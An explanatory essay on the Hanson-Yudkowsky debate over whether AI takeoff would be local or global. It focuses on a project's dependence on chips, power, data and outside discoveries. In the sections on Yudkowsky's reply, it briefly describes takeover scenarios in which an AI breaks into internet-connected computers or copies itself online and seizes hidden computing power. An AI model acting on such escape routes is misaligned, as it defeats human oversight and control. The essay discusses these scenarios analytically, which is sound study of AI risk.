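# Dependence on outside inputs and the locality of AI takeoff

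## What is a local AI takeoff, and what counts as an outside input?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the reference pages of the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the end point as a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. It calls a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades, and hard if it takes minutes, days or months.

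People also disagree about whether a takeoff would be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project becomes more capable than the rest of the world. The project may be a company, a company and its partners, or a country. The distinction matters because a country may contain suppliers that a company would have to pay. In a global takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together, with many owners' AI systems trading with one another and no owner far ahead of the others.

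Much of this vocabulary comes from a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. They argued in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong. MIRI collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later essays in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Early in the exchange, Hanson said he thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI written by programmers would jump without warning from almost no power to overwhelming power. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

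"Foom" is the debaters' word for a fast, local takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. It is not an acronym, according to the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word for things that go very fast relative to the observer. He pointed out that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, though its pace doesn't seem ridiculously fast to humans. He also thought his argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the world noticed such an AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

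Speed and locality are separate questions. Going by earlier transitions such as farming and industry, Hanson thought the next one might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Yudkowsky tried to sketch the AI version of this view, warning that he might have it wrong. In his sketch, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills briskly and foom collectively, and the benefits spread through a whole economy of suppliers and customers. Such a takeoff would be both very fast and global. A local takeoff could also be slow, if one project pulled steadily ahead of everyone else over decades.

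Leading the field is a much weaker condition than a local takeoff. When Yudkowsky asked how advanced nanotechnology might arrive, he compared three patterns that apply equally well to AI. The first is computing, which developed across many countries, with no person, company or state keeping an advantage long enough to compound it into control of the world. The second is the Manhattan Project, which briefly gave one country a huge military advantage at huge cost. In the third, a small group with an initial advantage outruns the world. Only the third is a local takeoff in the full sense, and it has no precedent among modern technologies.

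### How an AI system comes to exist

An outside input is anything a project needs but does not produce, including goods, services, staff, data, money and other people's discoveries. Following a single AI system from the beginning shows how many of these inputs there are.

Companies such as Nvidia design processor chips suited to the arithmetic that AI requires, but usually own no factories. Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design, and the largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Inside a foundry, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that use it. Memory manufacturers produce separate chips that store numbers near the processor while it works on them. Packaging plants mount processor and memory side by side and wire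 them into one unit.

A data centre houses thousands of the finished units, connects them and removes their heat. It needs electricity for as long as the chips run. A training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the training data, much of which is text, images and computer code that people produced for other purposes. Staff decide what to train, write the programs and find out why a run has failed. After training, the system still needs chips and electricity whenever somebody uses it, including when its developer uses it to work on the next system.

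Every firm in this chain has its own suppliers, so the chain has no obvious end. How far to trace it depends on what one wants to know.

### Goods and discoveries

A project can depend on the rest of the world in two ways, and the debaters often switched between them without saying so.

An AI undergoing a local takeoff may need outside goods to operate and grow. Yudkowsky gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that computers would help his team build better computer tools, which would then help it build even better ones. No matter how good his software is, someone in Engelbart's position still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. He could build his own chip factory and power station, but matching Intel's quality and the utility's price would cost a great deal.

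A project may also need outside discoveries to improve, since other people worked out most of what any laboratory knows how to do. Yudkowsky imagined a firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses. If that firm becomes 50% better at making progress, the progress it uses rises by half a percent. Even with full access to outside inputs, including all the chips it wanted, the firm would still advance at roughly the pace of the outside world.

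If contact with the outside ended, a project that relied on outside goods would have plans it could no longer carry out. A project that relied on outside discoveries could keep building what it already knew how to build, but it would have to find every further improvement itself. Any number of laboratories, including rivals, can use a published discovery at once, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. A few companies could deprive a project of chips by no longer shipping them, but depriving it of discoveries would require almost everyone to keep secrets.

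Yudkowsky once distinguished a "supply chain" from an "R&D chain" as separate things that a project might absorb. His example was a nanofactory, a machine that builds objects from atoms, including copies of itself, and comes with a library of useful designs. The owner would have plenty of factories, so if he failed to take over the world, it would be because he could not develop new designs, or use the existing ones, fast enough. Yudkowsky then added an "upload" to the nanofactory, a human mind running as software and able to do research, which brought the R&D chain inside as well. He supposed that if both arrived in an earlier age, the world might end in about five minutes. The reverse case, a laboratory that makes its own software breakthroughs but buys every chip it uses, is more familiar.

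People have good reason to conflate dependence on outside goods with dependence on outside discoveries, because goods are made using discoveries. This year's chip is faster than last year's because designers and engineers at other companies learned something, and the buyer gets the benefit without the knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that a firm can't improve the hardware it buys, or lower the price of its electricity, while other people do that work outside the firm. A single contract for chips can therefore involve both kinds of dependence. If the buyer learns to design its own chips, it has brought part of the discovery inside, but the manufacturing is still outside.

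### Stocks, flows and single sellers

Chips already running in a data centre are a stock, which the project keeps if deliveries stop. New chips and electricity are both flows, but interrupting them has different effects. Without electricity, the project can't run the chips it already has, whereas without new chips it can continue at its present size but can't expand by adding hardware. The stock then shrinks over years as chips wear out and aren't replaced.

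To illustrate a stock without a flow, Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950, loaded with today's software tools but no record of later history or science. He guessed that not even the Soviet Union could use it to take over the world. There would be only one such machine, because making more would require chip factories that did not yet exist.

Other inputs are harder to classify as stocks or flows. Data that a project has already collected are a stock, though a system may need fresh data about a changing world. Staff are closer to a flow, since they have to keep coming to work and can leave. Rented chips are part of the world's existing stock, but for the tenant they behave like a flow, because the owner can cut off access. A project can also get more computing from that stock without waiting for new chips to be made. Yudkowsky described an AI that starts on a thousand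 processors, improves too slowly, and then either breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more cloud computing.

The number of suppliers an input has also matters. A data centre that loses its electricity contract can look for another utility, or install gas turbines or solar panels. It will pay more and wait longer, but it will probably get power. A foundry that loses access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines can't buy them elsewhere, because only one company makes them. An input with one or very few suppliers and no quick replacement is a chokepoint. Chokepoints can be hard for buyers to see. A developer with three competing chip suppliers may seem well protected even though all three send their designs to the same foundry.

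Counting how much a project makes for itself can mislead. Yudkowsky imagined machinery that manufactures 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself but still needs one expensive computer chip from outside. Even at 99%, whoever sells the chip decides whether the machinery multiplies. Yudkowsky used the example to make a different point, that if self-replication comes by degrees, countries racing towards it may approach it more or less together, without one of them suddenly achieving it. Both points seem right. A project can gradually make more of its own parts, while the supplier of the last part can still stop it from replicating until the project makes that part too.

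### Why dependence is different from size

An AI project can be large and still depend on outside inputs. Suppose a company holds most of the world's AI capability but gets all its chips from a single foundry. If the foundry stops shipping, the company's lead over its rivals doesn't immediately change, but its stock of chips stops growing. The company also may not have achieved a local takeoff, because most of the world's *AI* capability may still be less than the combined capability of everyone else, including the people who know how to make chips.

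Small things can be self-sufficient. Hanson cites the cells in the human body, which produce most of what they need internally, and small tribes, which had a good deal of autonomy. But self-sufficiency did not make the tribes powerful. Hanson observes that small isolated groups are becoming more capable over time, but that small connected groups remain far more capable.

So dependence alone does not rule out a local takeoff. A project could rely on a dozen outside companies and still pull far ahead of the rest of the world, provided that they kept selling to it and it made the important discoveries itself. Self-sufficiency is not enough to produce a takeoff either, since an isolated village can be self-sufficient without growing quickly. Someone who objects that a project needs chips must also show that the sellers could and would refuse, that the project can grow no faster than they can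 deliver, or that they would end up with a large part of the gains. Hanson made the last of these arguments early in the debate, when he listed the things that keep competitors close together. He wrote that where firms need inputs from one another, the winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains.

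## Why did Robin Hanson expect no project to outgrow the economy around it?

Hanson's remark about suppliers was one item in a list at the end of an argument about tools. He opened the debate in November 2008 with four short posts that hardly mention AI. He wanted to know why a team that uses its own inventions to make better inventions doesn't get far ahead of everyone else.

### UberTool and Engelbart

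In *Fund UberTool?*, the opening post of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. Tools can also aid each other in a circle, as when good lathes cut accurate screws that go into better lathes. Where the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out soon. By his count, at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

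UberTool is an imaginary company that wants to cause such a burst on purpose. It has chosen a set of tools that aid one another, and it asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund a round of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that UberTool had even that chance.

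Hanson's test case was Engelbart, who came closer to carrying out UberTool's plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. Engelbart published his plan for computer tools in 1962, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson credited him with seeing early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and with knowing in some detail what those tools would look like. Engelbart's team had a head start in the right technology, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

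In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson explained the failure by arguing that a few key insights are not enough to make a tool useful. It also takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Presumably he would have returned with a clearer goal but still lacked most of the small insights.

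Engelbart's failure is weak evidence because it is only one case, and it is not a clean test of UberTool. UberTool hides its improvements, whereas Engelbart published his ideas and demonstrated his system in public. He also ran out of money, but money is an outside input too, so this arguably helps Hanson. The case also may not carry over to AI, because people still did the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools, a difference that was central to Yudkowsky's reply. Hanson put the burden of proof on the other side, asking what makes UberTool's plan reasonable for a small team of AI minds if it is unreasonable for UberTool.

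### What keeps competitors close together

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and listed fifteen things that influence how far the best firm ends up ahead of the others. Several widen the gap: unequal resources, past wins that make the next win easier, a resource that costs much less to grab and defend than it is worth, and quality that depends on a few crucial design choices. Information leaks narrow the gap, and shared standards help rivals use what leaks.

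The seventh item on the list is interdependence, meaning that a winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson did not say how large their share would be. He wrote of firms that need inputs "from each other", so the suppliers he described are also competitors. Paying a supplier that isn't in the race narrows the winner's lead over that supplier but doesn't directly help the winner's rivals. Such payments still matter to a local takeoff, because the project has to outgrow the rest of the world, including its suppliers.

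Hanson also discussed a related factor he called sharing deals, in which firms own large stakes in one another or form a cooperative. Because these firms mind less if another wins, Hanson thought they would tolerate a wider gap, but would also share more information, which tends to close it. Near the end of the debate, he suggested that AI developers who feared that another would succeed first could exchange shares or certain kinds of information.

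Nothing in the list guarantees a close race. Hanson's example of an extremely unequal one was our form of life, which seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form on Earth. The gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily by then. Farmers could copy their neighbours, but chimpanzees could learn very little from human inventors. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, so he and Hanson disagreed mostly about how strongly each factor would affect AI.

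### Dreams of autarky

Later that month Hanson posted extracts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*. Autarky means economic self-sufficiency. Hanson accused futurists, including himself and his friends, of expecting future systems to be far more independent than they are likely to be. Some imagined space colonies that would supply almost all their own mass and energy. Hanson pointed out that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to create, but that there was little interest in doing so. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, imagined factories much more independent than any that exist. Hanson replied that building one would take more than control over atoms, because a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and error recovery without human help.

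He then turned to what he called a local singularity, meaning a sudden local takeoff. He objected that innovation in each part of the world depends on advances in all the other parts. He argued that anyone who expects a local singularity must believe that a small group could keep producing advances in one field of technology at will, without relying on advances in other fields, and that great progress in that field alone would be enough to let the group take over the world.

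Hanson's claim about interdependence is broader than Yudkowsky's examples of the chip maker and the electric company suggest. In his view, a project with its own chip factories and power stations would still depend on everyone else's discoveries.

Hanson explained the futurists' mistake psychologically. He thought people picture their ideal political unit, and their future home, as the largely self-sufficient small tribe in which humans evolved. He saw a sign of this in people's willingness to restrict trade between nations without realising how much of their wealth comes from it. He may be right about the psychology, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. His argument therefore depends on his economic observation that isolated groups remain far behind connected ones.

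In the essay, Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for a human in conversation. He seems to have been wrong about how much one program would do, since single language models now converse fluently, translate and write programs. But these models are built with chips, text and research from a great many organisations, so it is less clear that he was wrong about how many people it takes to make one.

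### The economics of making everything yourself

In *Whither Manufacturing?*, posted in December 2008, Hanson discussed the popular idea of a nanotechnology appliance, the size of a fridge, that makes anything its owner can design. He thought people were generalizing too much from the personal computer. In the 1970s, many expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because big machines did calculations more cheaply. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, which led people to buy their own. Hanson saw no general law that production becomes more local over time, and he noted that computing was already becoming less local again.

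Large plants often make things more cheaply than small ones. Hanson cited a rough rule for bulk materials, by which a plant's output grows with its volume while the cost of building and managing its machinery grows with its surface area. Doubling a tank's height, width and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, which halves the cost per tonne. In general,

total cost ∝ output^(2/3), so cost per unit ∝ output^(−1/3).

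A project whose plant had a thousandth of a big supplier's output would therefore pay about ten times as much per unit. The rule is rough, and Hanson did not apply it to chips. He also listed advantages of small local plants: they save on transport, offer more varied products, try more varied methods and deliver faster.

He also argued, more importantly for a project that wants to take over its suppliers' work, that producers often don't really know how they achieve the quality they do. They rely on expensive, intelligent workers and might prefer to automate everything, but don't know how. Where patents and similar protections are weak, which Hanson took to be the usual case, a producer may also prefer to sell parts and keep its methods secret. Even a project with plenty of money could find nobody able or willing to sell it the knowledge it needs.

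Hanson concluded that how local manufacturing becomes will depend on how all these factors change, and he warned readers not to trust confident forecasts based on one or two of them. He limited his doubts about full automation to a world without full AI, and a project in the middle of a takeoff would have something close to it. Even then, he thought, fully automated manufacturing would not necessarily be local, because different groups might automate different stages and ship parts to one another.

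### The argument in steps

Hanson never set all this out as a single argument. Put together, the posts come to roughly the following:

1. Powerful technologies usually improve through many small advances, and only rarely through a few large ones.
2. Many organisations contribute those advances, so any one project makes only a small part of the progress it uses.
3. A project that tries to make everything for itself usually falls behind projects that trade.
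4. When a project trades, its suppliers share in its gains, and its rivals learn some of its methods.
5. AI is probably not a great exception to any of this.
6. So a single AI project will probably not outgrow the rest of the world. If AI speeds up growth, it will probably speed up the whole economy.

The claim that AI is no exception needs the most support. Hanson defended it in *Wrapping Up* by distinguishing a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular features). If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share common standards, the AI sector as a whole might grow very fast, but Hanson found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. He could imagine it if architecture mattered a great deal and one team could quickly find many powerful insights about it. Twenty insights that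 each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought that was nowhere near enough for an unimportant AI to take over the world. He guessed that it would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings.

Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and traced it to this question about insights, so his case rests more on discoveries than on goods. A project that could make all the important discoveries itself would still have to buy things, and its suppliers would take a share of its gains. Hanson never estimated that share, so we can't tell from his posts how much it would hold the project back.

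Hanson came closest to a worked example in *Emulations Go Foom*, which is about software copies of human brains. He expected several projects to race to make the first one, with the leader at most about a year ahead. Commercial success would then depend on thousands of small details of innovation and production, and on relations with key suppliers, marketers, distributors and regulators. Owners would put the emulations to work on many things, including better computer chips, and the whole world economy would soon speed up.

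### A tendency, or a law?

Hanson considered a sudden jump to overwhelming power very unlikely but did not rule it out. Without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he said, it was "hard to see how" the leader in emulations could get far enough ahead to take over the world. He thought that the leader might make many trillions more in profits than its competitors, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. This is a weaker claim than a law that no project can outgrow the economy it depends on. Successful young companies would be counterexamples to such a law, since they grow faster than their suppliers for a while.

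In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson also conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in modelling brains when the computers to run them already cost far less than human wages. If the group believed it was fighting a total war, it might refuse to cooperate with anyone and turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. He thought it far better for firms to seek profits and let themselves become interdependent, expecting other firms to do the same.

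This makes interdependence partly a matter of choice. A firm that expects peace and secure contracts has good reason to buy from the cheapest supplier, but a firm or government that expects its suppliers to cut it off may choose self-sufficiency even if that leaves it much poorer. Hanson's economics explains why most actors don't choose self-sufficiency, but it gives less reason to expect the same of an actor that is frightened or very ambitious.

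### The later versions

Hanson has repeated this conclusion for many years, with changes of emphasis. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of brain emulations. In it, Hanson argues against a scenario in which a small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of innovation and theft. The theft matters because an AI that steals its computing power doesn't pay suppliers, so they don't share in its gains.

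Hanson gave fifteen reasons, each a single clause, for thinking this scenario unlikely. The one most relevant to outside inputs is that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. If so, a project that buys its chips depends on the chip industry even for the pace of its software. Hanson also restated the argument about small insights, writing that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. A commenter on the passage complained that the works Hanson cites give much weaker support than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

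Three years later, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) shifted his emphasis from innovation to the size of firms. He compared fears of one dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. He noted that most scholars no longer expect this, and explained why with what economists call the make-or-buy decision. A firm does better to make something itself if it must coordinate the work closely with its core decisions, or if it can't easily write a contract for it. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, and smaller firms are more efficient.

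Hanson's post was prompted by a report by Drexler, who expected advanced AI to arrive as many separate services, often from separate companies. Hanson quoted the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who objected that in machine learning a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts. Hanson answered that even the best systems of the day had a lot of internal structure and that systems of much larger scope would need more. His make-or-buy rule can favour either side, though. If building advanced AI requires chip design, data centres and training to fit together closely, a developer following the rule would do more of that work in-house.

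In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would understand the problem better later. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, reported that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it. Someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars. Waiting is much easier to defend if AI advances gradually in many places, because the world would then have time to respond to the early examples.

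Hanson's main claim had barely changed by 2023, when he wrote that it is quite rare for advances to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. In a debate the following year, he accepted that the world economy might one day double every two months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. But he still held that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow faster than the world as a whole. His opponent agreed that a system grows together with its inputs, but replied that the inputs can change. Horses once supplied the human economy with transport, but stopped sharing in its growth when people no longer needed them.

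## How did Eliezer Yudkowsky reply?

Yudkowsky was already arguing in 2008 that a growing system can change what it needs from others. He first agreed with Hanson that Engelbart could never have pulled far ahead of the world, and in explaining why, he conceded most of Hanson's view of dependence.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of people's thinking a computer could take over. Cutting and pasting is much quicker than retyping a page, but the hard part of writing happens in the writer's brain, where the software can't help. If Engelbart overestimated the effort that goes into using a typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%. His tools helped people type up their ideas much more than they helped anyone have better ones, including ideas for better tools.

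Yudkowsky described this kind of feedback with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In a project that improves itself, k is the feedback gain, or how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If k is below 1, the gains shrink each round until the process dies out, but if k is above 1, they grow, and even a tiny excess can matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the example of the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. It grew that slowly only because a few of its neutrons were released late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

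Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's k was far below 1. He imagined a secretive team whose tools make it 50% more productive, which leads to a further 10% gain and then a further 1%. The team ends up about two-thirds more productive, but the world outside has a thousand times as many brains. Trade secrets wouldn't let the team outpace that world, because they only add a small private advantage to the progress that everyone else supplies.

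He said much the same about goods, arguing that a firm's gains can build on one another only in the work it does itself, not in making the chips and electricity it buys. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have taken off even with his own chip factory and power station, because he thought using computers to design better computers was too weak a feedback loop.

Both men thought dependence on outside inputs slows a project down. They disagreed about whether an AI project could handle enough of the process itself, and Yudkowsky suggested several ways it might.

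### Doing its own research

Engelbart's team fell behind because improving computers took the labour of thousands of engineers elsewhere, which he could not automate. But Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind could do more and more of those engineers' thinking.

Yudkowsky expected an early AI to need its programmers' help to keep improving, since it would stop almost immediately if left to itself. Later, its own improvements would become large enough to lead to others. Progress would become really fast once the AI could do AI theory, meaning that it could rewrite a standard AI textbook in addition to its own code. In 2013 he wrote that he thought an AI that could do computer science as well as a large number of sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would take off if any AI could. He guessed that a much less capable AI would be enough.

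To show why an AI doing research differs from a person using a computer, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date, or received computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that very little would change, and that chip speeds might double every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18, because the engineers' own thinking sets the pace. He then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they design. After 18 months the chips are twice as fast, so the engineers think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in nine months, and the one after that in four and a half. The intervals keep halving and add up to 36 months, by which point the speed would be infinite.

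In symbols, let t be time on an ordinary clock and y the time the engineers experience. If chip speed grows exponentially with the engineers' experience, and they experience time at the speed of their chips, then

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

which goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. (If the speed rises continuously instead of in jumps, this takes about 26 months instead of 36.) Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity, which physical limits rule out. He also noted that progress might depend more on building and testing than on thinking, in which case the speed of sensors and robot arms would set the pace.

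This example proves less about local takeoff than it seems to. To keep it simple, Yudkowsky put everyone on the chips, including the investors and customers, and gave them robots that kept up with their thoughts, so no slow human suppliers remained. At most, he showed that a whole civilisation running on its own computers could speed up enormously, which is close to what Hanson expected of brain emulations. He didn't show that a single company could do the same while its suppliers still worked at human speed.

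Commenting on Hanson's extracts about autarky, Yudkowsky wrote that automating one operation brings only a marginal improvement while people still control many others, because the system can't run at full speed until people control none of its operations. He expected automation to spread gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing.

Hanson's main objection was that economies already contain many loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialisation. Yet these loops usually produce steady exponential growth, partly because people pick the easiest gains first. He said anyone can get growth to infinity on paper by choosing two things that help each other and leaving out everything else. Yudkowsky replied that many causes of diminishing returns, such as bad incentives and regulation, come from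 human organisations and wouldn't apply inside a single mind. That seems right about incentives, but it doesn't address the easy gains, which a single mind would also use up first.

Yudkowsky also thought that perhaps ten major insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, whereas Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online essay written about fifteen years after the debate began, reviews both men's predictions and gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. It considers the question of insights hard to score, but finds that recent progress looks more like what Hanson expected. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred small things.

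This counts against the idea that a few brilliant people in a basement could find the whole path. It is weaker evidence against an AI that does research, because software that runs thousands of experiments at once can find small improvements well. This is probably the most promising of Yudkowsky's ways of escape today. Language models write and test code, and developers use them to help build the next models, so the loop is more direct than anything Engelbart had. But people still direct much of this work, and Yudkowsky's own remark about automation suggests that they could limit its speed.

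### Renting or taking more computers

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind, so it turns to other people's computers. If it didn't break into them, it might find a service with almost unlimited demand, rent a huge number of machines, and use half to provide that service and earn the rent, and the other half to improve itself.

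He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. But every later improvement would also run on the extra machines, which might raise k above 1. Adding uranium to a pile has a similar effect. Each atom behaves as before, but a neutron has more atoms to hit before it escapes.

How far a project can get this way depends on its initial size, which Yudkowsky expected to be small. He thought someone who properly understood intelligence could run a mind of roughly human ability on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996.

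*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts computing power as one of Hanson's clearest successes. The essay dates the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to 2012, when the makers of a program called AlexNet used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power that developers used for training runs doubled about every six months. The essay also quotes Yudkowsky admitting that he found it hard to analyse an AI that ran on enormous amounts of hardware from the beginning, because he expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms. He didn't rule out that case, which is what happened.

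Large projects have less to gain from other people's machines. If a project already runs on 1% of the world's suitable chips, taking over every other chip would multiply its computing power by only a hundred. The project would also struggle to hide the takeover. Renting machines is now routine, but the owner can raise the price or end the contract.

One commenter thought the essay gave Yudkowsky too little credit, because developers were learning to match older models with models a tenth of the size, trained with a tenth of the computation. Yudkowsky made a related argument in a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He accepted that the most interesting recent results came from spending huge amounts on computing, but he blamed this on the researchers' limitations rather than a basic fact about computer science. He could be right, and that would matter a great deal to an AI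 better at research than they are. It doesn't help a project get started, though, because the first such AI will run on whatever methods people have found by then.

In 2021, Yudkowsky was still describing this way of escape, in which an AI copies itself onto the internet and takes over as much computing power as it can be sure of hiding.

### Keeping what it learns to itself

Hanson expected AI systems to trade knowledge and skills with one another, much as firms trade goods. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. In 2008, programmers starting a new AI system sometimes used a public collection of examples, but they almost never used what another system had learned from those examples. Yudkowsky thought this was because the systems' designs were so different.

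Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with identical code would find it difficult to share what they had learned. If both see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, each has in effect written its thoughts in a private language. They could build a shared language from cases like the apple, but somebody would have to do the work. Improvements to the code would also be hard to pass on, because an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with a different program.

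If Yudkowsky was right, each AI would have to do most of its own learning and would keep most of the benefit. But a barrier to trade that stops rivals from using a project's discoveries also stops the project from using theirs. So it favours a local takeoff only if one project can make most of the important discoveries by itself.

Hanson answered that new technologies usually appear in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Steam cars and pneumatic mail tubes once seemed as reasonable as the things that replaced them. He expected AI developers to share more as they adopted common standards, and he thought loners who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that built on one another's work. Cyc was a project whose staff entered millions of facts about the world by hand. Hanson saw promise in it because other AI systems might be able to use its knowledge, but Yudkowsky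 thought it was nearly worthless.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right to expect AI before brain emulations, but calls Hanson the clear winner on sharing between AIs. Most developers now use neural networks, and most of the best-known systems share one design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks, and they can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

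Two commenters disagreed. One wrote that language models can train on each other's outputs but have no good way to exchange their internals, and that averaging seemed to work only for image generators. The other pointed out that developers mostly train each new system from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted. The first commenter was too pessimistic about averaging, since people now merge language models too. But they usually merge models derived from the same original, and Yudkowsky had allowed for roughly this exception, for AIs that share a design.

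The commenters may be right that models can't easily read each other's thoughts, but this matters less than it seemed to in 2008. Anyone with a copy of a model has everything it learned, without needing to understand any of it. A developer who can't get a copy can use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used text written by its R1 model to improve the reasoning of smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. The models came from three companies but didn't need a common language for concepts, because they could all learn from ordinary text.

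So the technical barrier that Yudkowsky described has turned out to be fairly low. Secrecy may also be a partial barrier. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model in 2023. But a company can't easily sell access to a model without letting customers see its outputs, so secrecy protects a commercial model less than one used only inside the company.

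People's writing is another outside input that a project might hope to do without. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that an AI could discard human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without it. Language models are later evidence for Hanson's view on this point, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But Hanson had also called it pure fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have come much closer to that than he expected.

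### Replacing industry

Yudkowsky's most ambitious suggestion for how an AI could stop depending on outside suppliers was molecular manufacturing. Machines that build things from atoms could get their raw materials almost anywhere, and if they could make solar cells, they could supply their own power. An AI with such machines would no longer need to buy chips or electricity.

Yudkowsky began with a simple version of the argument. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, so a group that built them a week before anyone else might seem certain to win. Yudkowsky then gave reasons to doubt this. Self-copying machines aren't weapons, so the group would still have to design weapons, or some other means of governing, and get them to work. He pointed to software, where people control every bit and still need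 millions of programmers to make the bits do what they want.

Machines can be more or less able to copy themselves, so a race between countries might also stay close. One country might have machines that build themselves from raw materials around them, while others have machines that need prepared ingredients and the rest still use assembly lines. Yudkowsky said he was willing to believe in a gradual path on which no country ever gained a decisive advantage.

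He believed this mainly because design is difficult, so he thought the danger would return once software could do the designing. He imagined a world that already has molecular manufacturing, in which one team produces working uploads a day before its rivals. Running at ten thousand times human speed, the uploads do more than a year of thinking in an hour and use it to make themselves faster. If people developed uploads while computers were still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed, and a day's lead would matter very little.

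Hanson asked whether the scenario assumed that a team could make everything on site with little loss of efficiency, and double its output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario didn't depend on making much. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would run plenty of uploads. In this version, the team still depends on outside industry for its computers, but it already has them.

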